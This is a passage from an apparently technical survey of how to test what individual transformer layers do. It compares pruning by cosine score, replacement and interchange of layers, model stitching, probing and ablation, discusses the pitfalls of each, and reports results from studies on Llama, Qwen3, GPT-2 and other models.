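Yun et al. and Kim et al. each deleted seven layers from the same two models and measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopedia articles. Their figures for the full models agree, so the methods are directly comparable.

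| Method of choosing seven layers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None deleted | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| Cosine score | 63.4 | 231.0 |
| Similarity between all pairs of layers | 27.9 | 22.2 |
| Perplexity after deleting each layer alone | 14.7 | 17.5 |

Using all the similarities works much better than using the cosine score, especially for Qwen3. Measuring the loss directly works better still, though it has an advantage here because it selects layers by the same kind of measure as the final test. Even the best of these models predicts text much worse than the original, so none of the seven-layer sets is redundant in the ordinary sense.

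### What the loss after removal includes

The loss after a removal is imperfect evidence about what a layer does, because deleting the layer also disturbs those that remain.

Removing a layer disturbs the network partly by giving later layers a kind of input they never received in training. *Prune & Comp* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B increases the size of the activations in the residual stream. Every layer increases it, and one early layer does so by more than 70%. Without that layer, the next layer still normalises its input and adds an update of roughly the usual size, but to a much smaller stream. Later updates are then larger relative to the earlier content than they were in the original network.

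The remedy is to multiply the stream by a constant that restores its usual size, which can be built into the existing weights. In Llama 3 8B, pruning five layers by cosine score raised average perplexity from 8.5 to 28.7. Correcting the size after each deletion, before choosing the next layer afresh, lowered it to 14.6. Some of the improvement comes from the fresh choice of layers. But each constant is the same for every input, so the loss it recovers was not due to missing information that only the deleted layer could supply. Without the correction, a removal test includes this loss in its measure of the layer's importance. Replacing or interchanging layers also gives later layers unfamiliar input, though it leaves no position empty.

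Other layers can also compensate for a deleted layer by supplying its contribution themselves, as BERT's later layers did after Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information. A removal test would then show little loss even if the model normally relies on the deleted layer. Hinostroza and colleagues found that some layers became more relevant and others less as they pruned Mistral on mathematics problems. Layer 17 went from moderately to highly relevant after they had deleted some later layers. Layer 31 became less relevant after they deleted layer 23, and they speculate that it had been correcting harm done by layer 23. Several layers whose deletion had at first improved accuracy also stopped looking harmful after layer 23 was deleted.

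For these reasons, the loss from deleting several layers can't be found by adding the losses from deleting each one alone. Write $\Delta(S)$ for the loss from deleting a set of layers $S$. If layers 5 and 9 both supply the same answer and either is enough, then $\Delta(\{5\})=\Delta(\{9\})=0$, but $\Delta(\{5,9\})$ is large. If layer 9 instead only cancels something harmful that layer 5 adds, deleting layer 9 alone does damage, but deleting both does none.

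The effect is large in practice. Hinostroza and colleagues ranked Mistral's layers once by their individual relevance on the mathematics problems and deleted the lowest eight together, which left an accuracy of 0.22. When they measured relevance again after each deletion, they removed a different set of eight and accuracy was 0.44. When they ranked layers by cosine score instead, the two procedures gave nearly identical results because the scores changed little between deletions.

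Deleting layers step by step doesn't guarantee a good set either. There are about 10.5 million ways to choose eight layers out of 32, and the procedure picks each layer before the later choices are known. Llama 3 8B scored 74.5% on HellaSwag after eight layers were deleted at once, and 71.5% after eight were deleted step by step. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, removing nine layers from Llama 3.1 8B step by step gave an average perplexity of 49.9, while ranking the layers once gave 28.2.

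## Replacing, swapping and stitching layers

Replacing a layer with another one, instead of deleting it, tests whether the other layer can stand in for it. Swapping two layers tests whether their order matters. Weight averaging merges two layers into one with the mean of their weights, to test whether their parameters are compatible. Stitching adjusts an earlier representation with a small trained map, to test whether later layers can then use it.

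### Measuring replacement and interchange

Garcia runs the same prompts through the original model and the altered one, and compares their next-token probabilities using KL divergence. If the original model gives token $w$ the probability $p(w)$ and the altered model gives it $q(w)$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If the original model gives two words a 50% probability each and the altered one gives them 30% and 70%, it is about 0.09.

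Let $p$ be the original model's predictions, $p_{i\leftarrow j}$ those after copying layer $j$'s weights into position $i$, and $p_{i\leftrightarrow j}$ those after exchanging the two layers. Averaging over prompts gives two distances:

$$d_{\text{repl}}(i,j)=\max\big(\mathbb E[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{i\leftarrow j})],\ \mathbb E[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{j\leftarrow i})]\big),$$

$$d_{\text{int}}(i,j)=\mathbb E[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{i\leftrightarrow j})].$$

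Replacement scores need to be compared in both directions and the maximum used, because copying layer A over layer B may be harmless even when copying B over A is harmful. In Qwen3-8B, the worse direction was typically about 1.5 times as bad as the other. Garcia calls a pair strongly similar if the maximum is below 0.05 and conditionally similar if it is below 0.10.

### Why layers that commute need not be substitutes

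Suppose layer $i$ comes directly before layer $j$, and they add the updates $g_i$ and $g_j$ to the residual stream. In the original order the output is $x+g_i(x)+g_j(x+g_i(x))$. Exchanging the layers gives $x+g_j(x)+g_i(x+g_j(x))$. The difference is

$$\big[g_j(x+g_i(x))-g_j(x)\big]-\big[g_i(x+g_j(x))-g_i(x)\big].$$

The first bracket is the dependence between layers that Kim and Lim measured, and the second is the same quantity with the layers reversed. Interchange is harmless if neither layer responds to the other's update, whatever the two updates contain. Copying layer $i$ over layer $j$ instead changes the output by

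$$g_i(x+g_i(x))-g_j(x+g_i(x)),$$

which is zero only if both layers compute the same update on that input.

Two layers can commute even when neither can replace the other or be deleted without loss. Suppose layer 5 records a verb's tense along one direction, layer 6 records sentiment along another, and neither reads what the other wrote. Swapping them doesn't change the output, but copying layer 5 over layer 6 records the tense twice and loses the sentiment. Deleting layer 6 also loses the sentiment.

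Garcia nevertheless uses interchange distance to choose which layers to remove, arguing that if two layers commute, each one's update barely depends on the other's, so removing the weaker layer takes away only one small term. But the updates of commuting layers can still depend strongly on each other, because the two brackets above may be large and cancel. For example, a layer that doubles the stream commutes exactly with one that triples it, yet the tripling layer adds twice as much when it comes second. Even if the removed term is small, it may contain the answer, which is also a weakness of the cosine score. Garcia says that experiments support the link between interchange and safe removal, but no theorem proves it.

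### Results for GPT-2-Medium

Garcia tested all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2-Medium, a 24-layer model from 2019, on 100 prompts of 128 tokens. Counting layers from 0, most pairs between layers 3 and 12 had a replacement distance below 0.10, and nine of the ten closest pairs lay between layers 4 and 8. The closest pair was layers 4 and 5, at 0.036. Replacement and interchange gave similar distances in this model. Every pair that included the first layer had a distance above 2.0.

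The scale of these distances is uncertain. For layers 4 and 5, the paper gives 0.036 for the worse direction and 0.001 for the average of the two directions, but distances can't be negative, so the average should be at least 0.018. The worse-direction and average distances rank the layer pairs almost identically, so the band of similar middle layers probably doesn't depend on which scale is right.

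Membership of the band was a poor guide to which layers the model could do without. Deleting layer 5 raised perplexity by 5.1%, and deleting layer 15, which is in none of the ten closest pairs, raised it by 5.4%. For each of the 276 pairs, Garcia also compared the distance between the two layers with the smaller of the perplexity increases from deleting one or the other. The rank correlation was −0.23, which means that this increase tended to be slightly larger for closer pairs, although Garcia reads the result as support for the method.

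### Results for two larger models

In Qwen3-8B, the interchange and replacement tests give different results. Garcia measured 102 pairs of layers up to three positions apart, on 500 prompts. Eighteen pairs had an interchange distance below 0.10, but the lowest replacement distance was 0.171. For layers 25 and 26, the interchange distance was 0.056 and the replacement distance was 0.334. Neighbouring layers in this model seem to perform different functions, but their order seems to matter little.

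The gap develops during training. In Pythia-1.4B, a 2023 model with public checkpoints, replacement distance exceeded interchange distance by an average of 0.03 before training and 0.40 at the end. Interchange should do less damage in any network because it keeps both layers' computations, but that can't explain why the gap grows. Garcia suggests that layers become specialised during training, while the order of neighbouring layers still matters fairly little.

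To see whether the choice of test matters in practice, Garcia used each test to choose layers for removal, then measured perplexity on 5,000 words of encyclopedia text. The table shows the percentage increase in perplexity. SLEB, a pruning method, removes layers one at a time and recalibrates after each removal.

| How the layers were chosen | Qwen3-8B, one layer | Qwen3-8B, three layers | Llama 3.1 8B, one layer | Llama 3.1 8B, three layers |
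|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 2.5 | 10.2 | 9.2 | 40.3 |
| Replacement | 11.2 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 39.1 |
| CKA | 9.6 | 24.3 | – | – |
| Cosine score | 2.5 | 20.3 | 24.1 | 489.5 |
| SLEB | 2.5 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 28.3 |
| One random set | 6.6 | 17.2 | 20.2 | 40.4 |

In Qwen3-8B, interchange did much better than replacement or CKA. Its 10.2% figure comes from a version that deleted all three layers from a block in the middle of the network, between layers 15 and 21. The figure was 15.3% for a version that spread the deletions out, not much better than for the random set.

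In Llama 3.1 8B, the two tests tied, although interchange distance was lower than replacement distance for all 31 adjacent pairs. Replacement distances were already small, with 27 pairs below 0.05. With three layers removed, the random set did as well as the set chosen by either test, so the tie doesn't show that both tests are good ways to choose layers to remove.

The contrast in Qwen3-8B is less secure than it appears in the table. The paper's stated rule scores each layer by its smallest distance to any partner and removes the lowest-scoring layer first. By the published replacement distances, the replacement run should have removed layer 15 or 17 first, but it removed layer 32. The interchange run removed layer 17, though the closest interchange pair was layers 25 and 26. Perhaps the selections came from an earlier set of measurements. Deleting layer 17 caused only a 2.5% degradation,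 so a replacement run that followed the published distances might have tied with interchange.

A separate, smaller test on the same model also points the other way. Across pairs of layers, removal cost had a rank correlation of 0.78 with replacement distance and 0.62 with interchange distance. For individual layers, scores based on either distance predicted removal cost better than CKA or the cosine score, which both had correlations of about 0.35.

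This study has a single author, and its perplexity figures for Qwen3-8B come from only 22 overlapping windows of text. It gives good reason to think that replacement and interchange measure different things in some models. The claim that interchange is several times safer as a guide to pruning needs independent replication.

### Checking the cosine-score results on Llama

The cosine score's 489.5% on Llama 3.1 8B is bad enough to need checking against other work. In Garcia's ranking, layers 2, 3 and 5 changed their input least. In earlier results on Llama models, the low scores were much deeper. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) found that in Llama 2 7B and 13B, deeper layers change their input less than earlier ones do, except for the last layer. Men and colleagues also found low scores in deep layers.

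Llama 3.1 is a different model, so its ranking could really differ. But the residual stream grows with depth in both models, which should lower the scores of later layers. Until someone explains the early-layer selections, the 489.5% figure is poor evidence about the cosine score as other researchers use it. The score may still be a bad guide for this model, since deleting seven layers by cosine score raised perplexity about tenfold in the pruning comparison described earlier.

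### Averaging the weights of two layers

Averaging the weights of two layers that compute exactly the same function can produce a layer that computes a different one. For example, a layer might have two ReLU neurons, where the first reads input 1 and writes to output 1, and the second reads input 2 and writes to output 2. Another layer with the same neurons in the opposite order computes the same function, so replacement and interchange are both harmless. But in the averaged layer, each neuron reads the mean of the two inputs and writes half its value to each output. For the input (1, −1), the original layers give (1, 0) and the averaged layer gives (0, 0).

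Something similar may happen in real models. When Garcia merged layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2-Medium, the closest pair under replacement, perplexity rose by 677%, whereas deleting layer 5 raised it by 5.1%. So a bad result from averaging isn't evidence that two layers do different work. It also doesn't rule out merging in general, since Garcia notes that LaCo, a 2024 merging method, had strong reported results on larger Llama models.

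### How to stitch two networks

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. Two papers developed it into a way of comparing representations in 2021: *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak) and *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues).

1. Take the source network $f$ up to layer $i$ and the receiving network $g$ from layer $j+1$ onwards. Freeze the weights of both.
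2. Join them with a map $T$, so that the stitched network computes $g_{>j}(T(f_{\le i}(x)))$. The map is usually affine. In a transformer it is the same for every token.
3. Set $T$ to the least-squares fit from the source's activations to the receiver's. Csiszárik and colleagues found that this start gave the most reliable results.
4. Train $T$ on the task, leaving everything else frozen.
5. Measure the stitching penalty on test data, which is the stitched network's error minus the receiver's own error.
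6. Repeat with an untrained source network. If the penalty is still small, the map is powerful enough to learn the task by itself.

Stitching can test early layers, where a linear probe does badly, because the receiving network's later layers can finish the computation. The penalty is also easy to interpret. A penalty of 3 percentage points means that using the other network's early layers lowers accuracy by 3 points, while the difference between a CKA of 0.9 and 0.8 has no such interpretation.

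### Stitching compared with CKA

Bansal and colleagues found that stitching together image networks trained from different starting points raised error by at most 3 points at every layer. CKA between the same kinds of networks varied widely and could be close to zero. Between a network trained with labels on CIFAR-10 and one that had learned its features without labels, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but stitching never raised error by more than 3 points.

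They explain the difference by noting that adding 1,000 random neurons to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, while a stitch can discard them. The same thing happens with the invented layers from earlier if the receiver's representation is $A=[t,3a]$ and its later layers use only $t$. $B=[t,3b]$ stitches into it perfectly even though their CKA is 0.012, while no map can make $C=[3a]$ work, despite a CKA of 0.994.

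Stitching is also directional, so it can show that one representation is better than another, whereas CKA is symmetric and can show only that they differ. When Bansal and colleagues stitched the early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images into one trained on 10,000, the second network improved.

Csiszárik and colleagues measured CKA between the mapped activations and the receiver's own activations while training a stitch, and found that it fell as the stitched network got better at the task. They then stitched a network to itself, starting from the identity map, and trained the map to lower CKA while preserving performance. CKA fell below 0.7 with essentially no change in accuracy. For ordinary stitches between ResNets, the average CKA was 0.92.

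Theory connects the two measures in one direction. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA, can bound the error after stitching. Such a bound is consistent with the cases where CKA is low and stitching works. It can't be tight for a pair like $A$ and $C$, which combines almost perfect alignment with complete failure on the task.

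### When a stitch succeeds without shared features

A stitch is trained only for good performance on the task, so it may succeed without reproducing the receiver's usual input. *Model Stitching* (2023) raised this concern after finding that even distant layers could often be stitched with high accuracy.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested methods for measuring layer similarity on ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they looked for the most similar layer in the same network, which should be the layer itself, and in another network of the same design, which should be the one at the same depth. The table shows how often each method found the expected layer.

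| Method | Same network, ResNet (%) | Same network, transformer (%) | Different networks, ResNet (%) | Different networks, transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |
| Stitch trained on the task | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Least-squares stitch, scored by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Least-squares stitch, scored by fitting error | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |

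For matching layers between two transformers, the trained stitch did little better than picking one of the 12 layers at random. Even within one transformer, a layer usually scored higher when stitched to some other layer than to itself.

To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector at each layer to tell the receiver's normal activations from unusual ones. In most cases the detector completely separated the stitched activations from the normal ones, even though the stitched network was accurate. The trained map produced inputs that the receiver never gets in ordinary use but still classifies correctly. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself.

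They address this by keeping the least-squares map from step 3 and skipping the training. The map is fitted only to reproduce the receiver's activations, so when it gives good accuracy, the activations look normal. This method also tracked losses in probe accuracy better than CKA did when they removed small components from a representation. Its rank correlation with those losses was between 0.86 and 0.92 over six combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA.

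The objection counts against stitching as a measure of similarity, which must rate a layer as most similar to itself, but not as a test of whether a representation holds enough information for the task. A late layer of a classifier has already separated the classes, so feeding its activations into an early position may well work better than using the early layer's own. Balogh and Jelasity themselves say that the trained version can still show a lack of functional similarity. If even a map trained for the purpose fails, the later layers probably can't use the representation, although Csiszárik and colleagues warn that training sometimes gets stuck on a poor map.

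### Invariance-aware stitching

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) made a related objection by showing that a stitch can join networks that rely on entirely different cues. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) replied with a stricter version of the test in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, which first appeared in 2025.

Their clearest example uses CIFAR-10 images with added coloured pixels that indicate the class. A network trained on these images learns to classify them by the pixels and does only slightly better than chance on normal photographs. Its deep layers still score as highly compatible with a network that recognises the objects when the two are compared by ordinary stitching. This happens because both representations separate the ten classes, so the stitching layer only has to map each class in one to the same class in the other.

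The stricter version changes the images used to train the stitch. For each image $x$, Athanasiadis and colleagues start from random noise and adjust it until the source network's representation of it almost exactly matches that of $x$. They then train the stitched network to match the receiver's response to this new image. If the source uses only the coloured pixels, the new image needn't contain anything the receiver would classify as a cat, so the receiver's response gives the stitch no consistent pattern to learn. If both networks use the same features, the receiver responds to the new image as it did to $x$.

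When the stitch was trained this way and tested on ordinary images, similarity with the pixel-based network fell quickly to chance level, while a receiver stitched to itself still matched. The new version also largely stopped the stitch from exploiting coloured pixels that neither network had seen in training.

Athanasiadis and colleagues compared their method with CKA, computed on both normal and generated images. The generated images revealed differences between networks that ordinary CKA and ordinary stitching had both missed. But their method's score and CKA on generated images could still differ considerably, so CKA on generated images still doesn't test whether the receiving network can use a representation.

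The reply deals with the failures it was designed for. It is harder to say whether it gives the right answer in other cases because, as Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge, no independent standard of functional similarity exists to check it against. They judged the results by whether these matched intuition, and they tested only image classifiers.

### Stitching layers of one network

Most of these experiments join two separately trained networks. A small penalty then shows that the networks learned representations that each other's later layers can use, but it doesn't show whether either network has redundant layers. Testing for redundancy requires stitching layers within the same network, and the meaning of the result depends on the direction of the stitch.

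Stitching layer 3 to the input of layer 10 replaces layers 4 to 9 with an affine map. If the penalty is small, an affine map can supply everything the task needs from those six layers. Deleting the layers is equivalent to stitching with the identity map, and rescaling the residual stream after a deletion, as Chen and colleagues did, is a stitch with one adjustable number. A trained stitch is therefore better at separating the loss of a layer's contribution from the disturbance that deletion causes. As with probes, this works only if the map is limited in capacity.

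Stitching layer 9 to the input of layer 4 makes the network run layers 4 to 9 twice. A small penalty shows that layer 9's representation still holds what the later computation needs for the task, but not that any of the repeated layers are dispensable. Almudévar and Ortega expect stitching in this direction to fail when layers discard information.

Invariance-aware stitching adds little here. Two images with the same representation at layer 9 produce the same final output, because everything after layer 9 depends only on that representation. If the stitch is trained on the network's outputs, the generated images would therefore give it the same targets as the originals. They could make a difference only if the stitch is trained to reproduce the activations at an earlier layer, which may still differ between the two images.

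Stitching tests the representations of the two layers it connects, so success in either direction also doesn't mean that the layers compute the same function. Only replacement puts one layer's computation in the other's place.

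## Combining the tests to judge what a layer does

A claim about what a layer does usually needs several tests, because similarity scores, probes and layer removal each measure something different. Similarity scores and probes are a sensible place to start, since they take much less compute than removing layers one at a time.

### A procedure for checking a claim

1. State the claim and the task. "Layer 20 is redundant" is too vague to test, but "skipping layer 20 lowers accuracy on film-review sentiment by less than one percentage point" could turn out false. Choose the margin and the way of scoring answers before running anything. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on a method that fixes such margins in advance.
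2. Choose inputs from that task, in the format the model will meet in the final test. Keep separate inputs for training probes, choosing layers and measuring the result.
3. Measure the layer's similarity to its neighbours, and check that the chosen token varies between inputs. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) reports a CKA near zero between the input and output of RoBERTa's first layer. The cause was the summary token, which has the same embedding in every text, so centring turned the input matrix into zeros.
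4. Probe every layer, then use conditional probing to find what this layer adds to the others.
5. Remove the layer and measure the loss. Skipping a layer sets its update to zero, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. Repeat the test with the layer's average update in place of zero, and then remove the layer together with others that might compensate for it.
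6. If the claim is that two layers do the same job, replace or interchange them. Publish the distances as well as the layers chosen, since the two conflicted in Garcia's results for Qwen3-8B.
7. Repeat the tests on a second dataset with reworded prompts, and on a second task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that the components that seemed crucial for a task changed with a new batch of the same kind of data, and also when they rephrased the prompts.
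8. Report uncertainty, comparing the intact and altered models question by question.

Removal tests need extra care because the rest of the network can hide the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the loss can be hidden without a backup switching on. They studied true-or-false judgements in four language models and found neurons that oppose an earlier signal in proportion to its strength, even when nothing has been removed. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, which can hide the loss. Of the 81 downstream directions they tested, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it.

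Suppose a layer adds 5 units of evidence for the right answer and a later layer responds by subtracting 3. Deleting the earlier layer lowers the evidence by only 2 units. That is the right figure for pruning the model, but it understates the layer's own contribution. Deleting both layers also lowers the evidence by 2, so it wouldn't reveal that the later layer counteracts the earlier one. Deleting only the later layer would, because the evidence would rise by 3.

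Sampling error is often larger than the losses people report. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that on a test with 164 problems, a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of 4 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting differences on individual questions, with a correction when questions come in related groups.

If the result is a list of layers, that list is also uncertain. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) suggests repeating the selection on at least 100 random resamples of the inputs and comparing the selections by their Jaccard index, the number of components in both selections divided by the number in at least one. It proposes a minimum average of 0.8. This is strict for short lists, since two seven-layer lists that share six layers score 6/8, or 0.75.

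### Reading three results together

The table covers every combination of three results. "Decodable" means a linear probe on the layer performs nearly as well as the oracle, and "harmless" means the loss from removal is within the chosen margin.

| Similar to neighbour | Task decodable | Removal harmless | Possible readings | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The task does not need the layer, or other layers compensate | Remove it together with its neighbours |
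| Yes | Yes | No | Later layers amplify a small but necessary update, or the altered stream disrupts them | Restore the stream's usual size after removal |
| Yes | No | Yes | The layer plays no part in the task, or a linear probe misses the information | Try a small nonlinear probe with a control task |
| Yes | No | No | The layer supports something more general, such as fluent text, or acts on other tokens | Remove it on an unrelated task, and probe other tokens |
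| No | Yes | Yes | The layer makes large changes that the task ignores, while the stream carries the answer past it | Probe what it adds to earlier layers, and remove it on a second task |
| No | Yes | No | The layer adds task information or prepares it for later use, or its removal disrupts everything | Probe what it adds, then copy its update between inputs |
| No | No | Yes | The layer serves other tasks, or other layers can take over an early step | Remove it on other tasks and in combination |
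| No | No | No | The layer performs an early step towards the answer, or its removal disrupts everything | After removal, check whether probes on later layers still work |

OLMo's layer 16 is needed even though it is similar to its neighbour. Layer 1 of the three-number network described earlier is dissimilar to its neighbour but can be removed, because it changes only a number that doesn't affect the answer.

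These three results cannot identify a layer whose task information is decodable but unused. Skipping a layer removes only that layer's update, while anything earlier layers wrote remains in the residual stream. The network may therefore rely heavily on the information present at that depth even if skipping the layer does no harm. Testing whether the network uses this information requires changing the information itself.

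*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example of unused information. A network receives three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and computes three hidden values, $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. It outputs only the second value. A probe recovers $i+j$ perfectly from the first hidden value, but changing that value doesn't affect the output.

In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) looked for the same gap in Llama 3.3 70B. The model played both sides of 28 conversations about planning research, in which speakers had one of four levels of expertise but never stated it outright. At layer 8, a probe on the token just before the model's next turn identified the other speaker's level with 79% accuracy, compared with 32% from surface features of the text and 25% from guessing. By layer 40, the probe's accuracy was close to chance.

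They then took pairs of conversations that differed only in one speaker's expertise, and added the difference between the two sets of activations to one of the runs. A score of 1 means that this moved a readout at the last layer all the way to the other conversation's value. Patching at layer 8 scored 0.01, and patching at layer 36 scored 0.86. Part of that rise is expected, since fewer layers remain to overwrite a change made close to the readout. The low score at layer 8 is more informative, because it indicates that the copy of the expertise information at that token and depth hardly matters. It doesn't show that the model ignores expertise, since if the patch changed only the probed token, later attention could still retrieve the same information from the rest of the conversation.

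*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that a common shortcut, deleting the direction a probe reads and checking whether performance falls, can mislead. Suppose a representation holds the answer twice, as $h=(y,y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0,y)$, and a new probe can read the answer perfectly from the second. Performance falls if later layers read the first copy and stays the same if they read the second, but neither outcome shows whether the network needs the answer at that layer. In every small network that Jiang checked, a probe refitted after the deletion recovered the original probe's accuracy.

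Elazar and colleagues used a slower method on BERT, deleting directions until no new probe works. This can reverse the conclusion drawn from deleting only one direction. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M to track whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Deleting one direction lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 points. Deleting 256 directions removed 71% of the model's advantage over guessing, while deleting 256 random ones removed 2%. Refitting the probe is a quick way to check whether a deletion has removed anything.

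### A hypothetical case

In this invented example, an engineer notices that layers 19 and 20 of a 32-layer language model are very similar. The engineer claims that layer 20 is redundant for judging film reviews because it repeats layer 19. The model writes "positive" or "negative" after each review. The engineer decides in advance to call a removal harmless if the whole 95% interval for the loss in accuracy is below one percentage point.

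In a first test on 2,000 reviews, skipping layer 20 lowers accuracy by 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 1.2. This result is inconclusive, so the engineer collects 8,000 new reviews and analyses them separately. The intact model gets 94.0% of the new reviews right.

| Measurement | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Debiased CKA, layers 19 and 20 | 0.99 | – |
| Cosine score of layer 20 | 0.01 | – |
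| Probe accuracy: layer 19, layer 20, oracle | 92.9%, 93.0%, 93.5% | – |
| Probe gain from adding layer 20 to layers 1–19 | 0.1 points | −0.2 to 0.4 |
| Loss from skipping layer 20 | 0.4 points | 0.0 to 0.8 |
| Loss from skipping layer 19 | 0.5 points | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Loss from skipping both | 6.1 points | 5.5 to 6.7 |
| Loss from copying layer 19's weights into layer 20 | 3.2 points | 2.7 to 3.7 |
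| Loss from skipping layer 20, hotel reviews with a reworded prompt | 0.5 points | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Loss from skipping layer 20, arithmetic word problems | 17.0 points | 14.1 to 19.9 |

The interval for skipping layer 20 comes from the reviews on which the two versions disagree. Only the intact model is right on 152 of these reviews, and only the altered model is right on the other 120. The difference is 32 reviews, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{272}\approx 16.5$ reviews, or 0.2 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give an interval that reaches 1.1 points, and the result would still be inconclusive.

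Layer 20 is similar to its neighbour, layer 19, the task can be decoded from it, and removing it alone does no harm. The next test in the table of patterns is to remove both layers. Skipping both reduces performance far more than the sum of the drops from skipping each one separately, so layer 20 is dispensable only while layer 19 remains. This may be because each layer can compensate for the other's absence, or because the network can tolerate one skipped layer but not two.

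The engineer's explanation is also wrong. Replacing layer 20 with a copy of layer 19 does eight times as much damage as removing layer 20, so layer 20 does not just repeat layer 19. The arithmetic result also rules out calling layer 20 redundant in general.

The tests support only the claim that skipping layer 20, with all other layers in place, lowers this model's accuracy on the sentiment of film and hotel reviews by less than one point. The engineer has not tested whether the model uses the sentiment information present at layer 20, and should make no claim about that.

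### The 2025 study of retrieval, knowledge and reasoning

Claims about what a layer is for go further than claims about whether it is redundant. Song and colleagues based their claims about layers' roles on removal tests in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, the original 7-billion-parameter Llama from 2023, and a distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They concluded that knowledge and retrieval depend mainly on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones.

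The evaluation scored answers in three ways. One compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, another scores the probability of a continuation, and the third has the model write until it reaches an answer. The table groups the two probability-based methods together.

| Task | Model | Scoring | Where removal hurt most |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad exam) | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B | Probabilities | Earliest layers |
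| MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B | Written answers | Large losses in middle and deep layers too |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | Llama 3.1 8B | Probabilities | Early layers, by up to 30 points |
| MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics) | Llama 3.1 8B | Probabilities | Early layers, by up to 6 points, with some loss in the middle |
| Looking up a value by its key | Llama 3.1 8B | Probabilities | First few layers, by up to 80 points |
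| Looking up a value by its key | Original Llama 7B | Probabilities | First two layers, by up to 60 points, with smaller losses at layers 8 and 10 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Qwen3-8B | Written answers | Layers including 6, 23 and 35, by over 50 points at worst |
| GSM8K with written reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B, original and distilled | Written answers | Early and middle layers, by 60 points or more |

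They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, with and without supporting evidence in the prompt. The evidence raised accuracy and reduced the damage from removing layers, most of all for middle and deep layers.

The MMLU comparison is the strongest part of the study, because the models and questions stay the same and only the scoring changes.

The effect of scoring also weakens the study's main conclusion about the roles of layers. Song and colleagues scored the retrieval and commonsense tasks by probabilities and GSM8K by written answers, so the kind of task and the kind of scoring changed together. The contrast between knowledge in shallow layers and reasoning in deep layers could come largely from the scoring. MathQA is the closest to a control because it tests mathematics but is scored by probabilities, and removing deep layers did little damage there. Even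 on GSM8K, the worst losses in Llama 3.1 8B with written reasoning came from removing early and middle layers.

Song and colleagues also removed individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention step. In layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, removing any one of certain heads, which they call reasoning heads, lowered the GSM8K score by about 60 points, while removing most other heads had little effect. But layer 35 is the model's last layer, and a last layer may be needed to produce any sensible text. Repeating the removals on a writing task that doesn't require reasoning would help to separate the two explanations.

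In the distilled Llama, removing one head lowered accuracy by at most about 3 points in layer 12, 1.5 in layer 18 and 0.8 in layer 30. The study reports no error bars. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, so an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The smaller losses could easily be noise, especially since each is the largest loss among 32 heads.

A final set of experiments swapped the output matrices of attention layers between the original and distilled Llama. Putting matrices from the distilled model into the original slightly improved performance in the middle layers, while the reverse swap lowered performance by up to 6 points in early and middle layers. These swaps help show where distillation changed the model, but they don't test whether two layers of one model do the same job.

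### Why the scoring matters so much

Removing layers can ruin a model's writing while barely affecting its ability to choose between options. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) deleted the feed-forward step from eight layers of Mistral 7B. Accuracy fell only from 62.1% to 59.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but from 48.4% to zero on GSM8K, where the model has to write out solutions to math problems.

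They traced the difference to the last stage of the computation. Pruning changed the hidden activations and the raw scores for each token only slightly, but converting those scores into probabilities over the whole vocabulary amplified the change. A multiple-choice test compares a few tokens once, whereas a written answer requires a choice from the whole vocabulary at every step, and each mistake becomes part of the next input. If an altered model has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, it has only a 22% chance of finishing a 150-token solution without one.

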